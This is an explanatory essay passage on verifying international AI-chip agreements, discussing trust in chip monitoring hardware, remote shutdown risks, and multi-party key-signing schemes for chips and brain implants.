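In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden access for the United States. The regulator cited American lawmakers' plans for chip tracking. NVIDIA denied that the chip had such access, and The Decoder reports that the company's location software later drew the same suspicion. China can't verify the denial from NVIDIA's statement alone, and the United States has the same problem when a buyer reports where a chip is.

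An agreement between the two countries on AI chips would face this problem in both directions. The country that owns the chips would need to know that nobody abroad could switch them off or copy the work they do. The inspecting country would need to know that the owner could not forge the chips' reports. If either supplied the hardware alone, the other would have good reason to refuse it. Both would probably need:

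- the full design of the security circuit and its permanent memory
- the right to pick chips at random from each batch and take them apart
- a way to create the secret keys that leaves neither side with a copy
- their own equipment to check the chips' signatures
- a complete record of what the security circuit sends out

From 2007, British and Norwegian researchers worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament, which was how an inspector could confirm that an object is a warhead when its owner can't reveal the design. Together they built a detector that measured radiation but showed only a pass or a fail. If the teams make several copies, one side can choose which to use and which to take apart, so neither can tamper with a copy without risking discovery. This approach suits a simple instrument but would be much harder with something as complex as an AI chip.

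Hardware that only reports is easier for states to accept than hardware that can also shut a chip down, because a false shutdown during a crisis could disable a country's hospitals or armed forces, while a false report leads only to an argument. Rival states might therefore agree on sealed monitoring devices long before either would accept operating licences from the other. However, monitoring alone would not stop a country from openly breaking the agreement and keeping its chips running.

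A 2025 article in Transformer sets out the argument that foreign buyers who suspect that American chips are used for spying will turn to suppliers such as Huawei, which would leave the United States with less influence over how those buyers use AI. Chinese chips were still well behind at the time, so the threat was limited, but it would grow as those chips improved.

### Who should hold the keys?

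Anybody who can enforce a limit remotely can also abuse that power. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery worth millions of dollars from a dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, somebody locked the machines remotely so the thieves couldn't use them. Most people would approve of that, but the same function could disable the tractor of a farmer who had criticised the manufacturer or lived in a country under sanctions.

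A government may also demand that a company use its control over its devices. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in. Governments would be at least as tempted by an implant maker's signing key. A court could order an update that copied a suspect's brain recordings, and an authoritarian government could demand one without a court order. With stimulators, an update could also change a person's mood or movements against their will.

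The simplest protection is to leave out the remote off switch, as the Chip Security Act does. This makes the Act much harder to abuse, but also less effective against smugglers. Location records carry a smaller risk, although a list of where every advanced chip is and who uses it would be useful to spies and anyone planning to attack data centres.

Where remote control is necessary, several parties can share the keys. Suppose seven parties hold one key each. For illustration, each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an urgent and legitimate change is needed. If they behave independently, the number of signatures required has these effects:

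| Signatures required | Chance that enough holders agree to an abuse | Chance that an urgent change fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 52% | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 52% |

A single holder would have a 10% chance of each failure, so requiring four or five signatures makes both less likely. But this result assumes that the holders act independently. Seven American companies and agencies might all obey the same court order or give in to the same president, and would then offer hardly more protection than one. Independence requires holders in different countries, with different interests, including some who would lose from an abuse. These differences also make deadlock more likely, and a deadlock over a security update could leave a known flaw unpatched on every chip.

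The number of signatures required should therefore depend on what the action could do. For AI chips, an update that fixes a flaw without changing any rule might need three of seven, while a shutdown might need six, including one from the owner's country. The owner's government could still protect a violator, but that weakness is worth accepting because rival states are unlikely to agree to anything stricter and the agreement would still cover most violations.

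The patient, the clinician and the regulator should each be able to return an implant to its safe mode without the others' approval. Widening the stimulation limits or granting new access to recordings should require several signatures, always including the patient's. Requiring the patient's signature protects against a government that controls the maker and the regulator, unless it can force the patient to sign. No signature scheme can prevent that coercion, which is another reason to set the maximum charge in circuitry that no combination of signatures can change.
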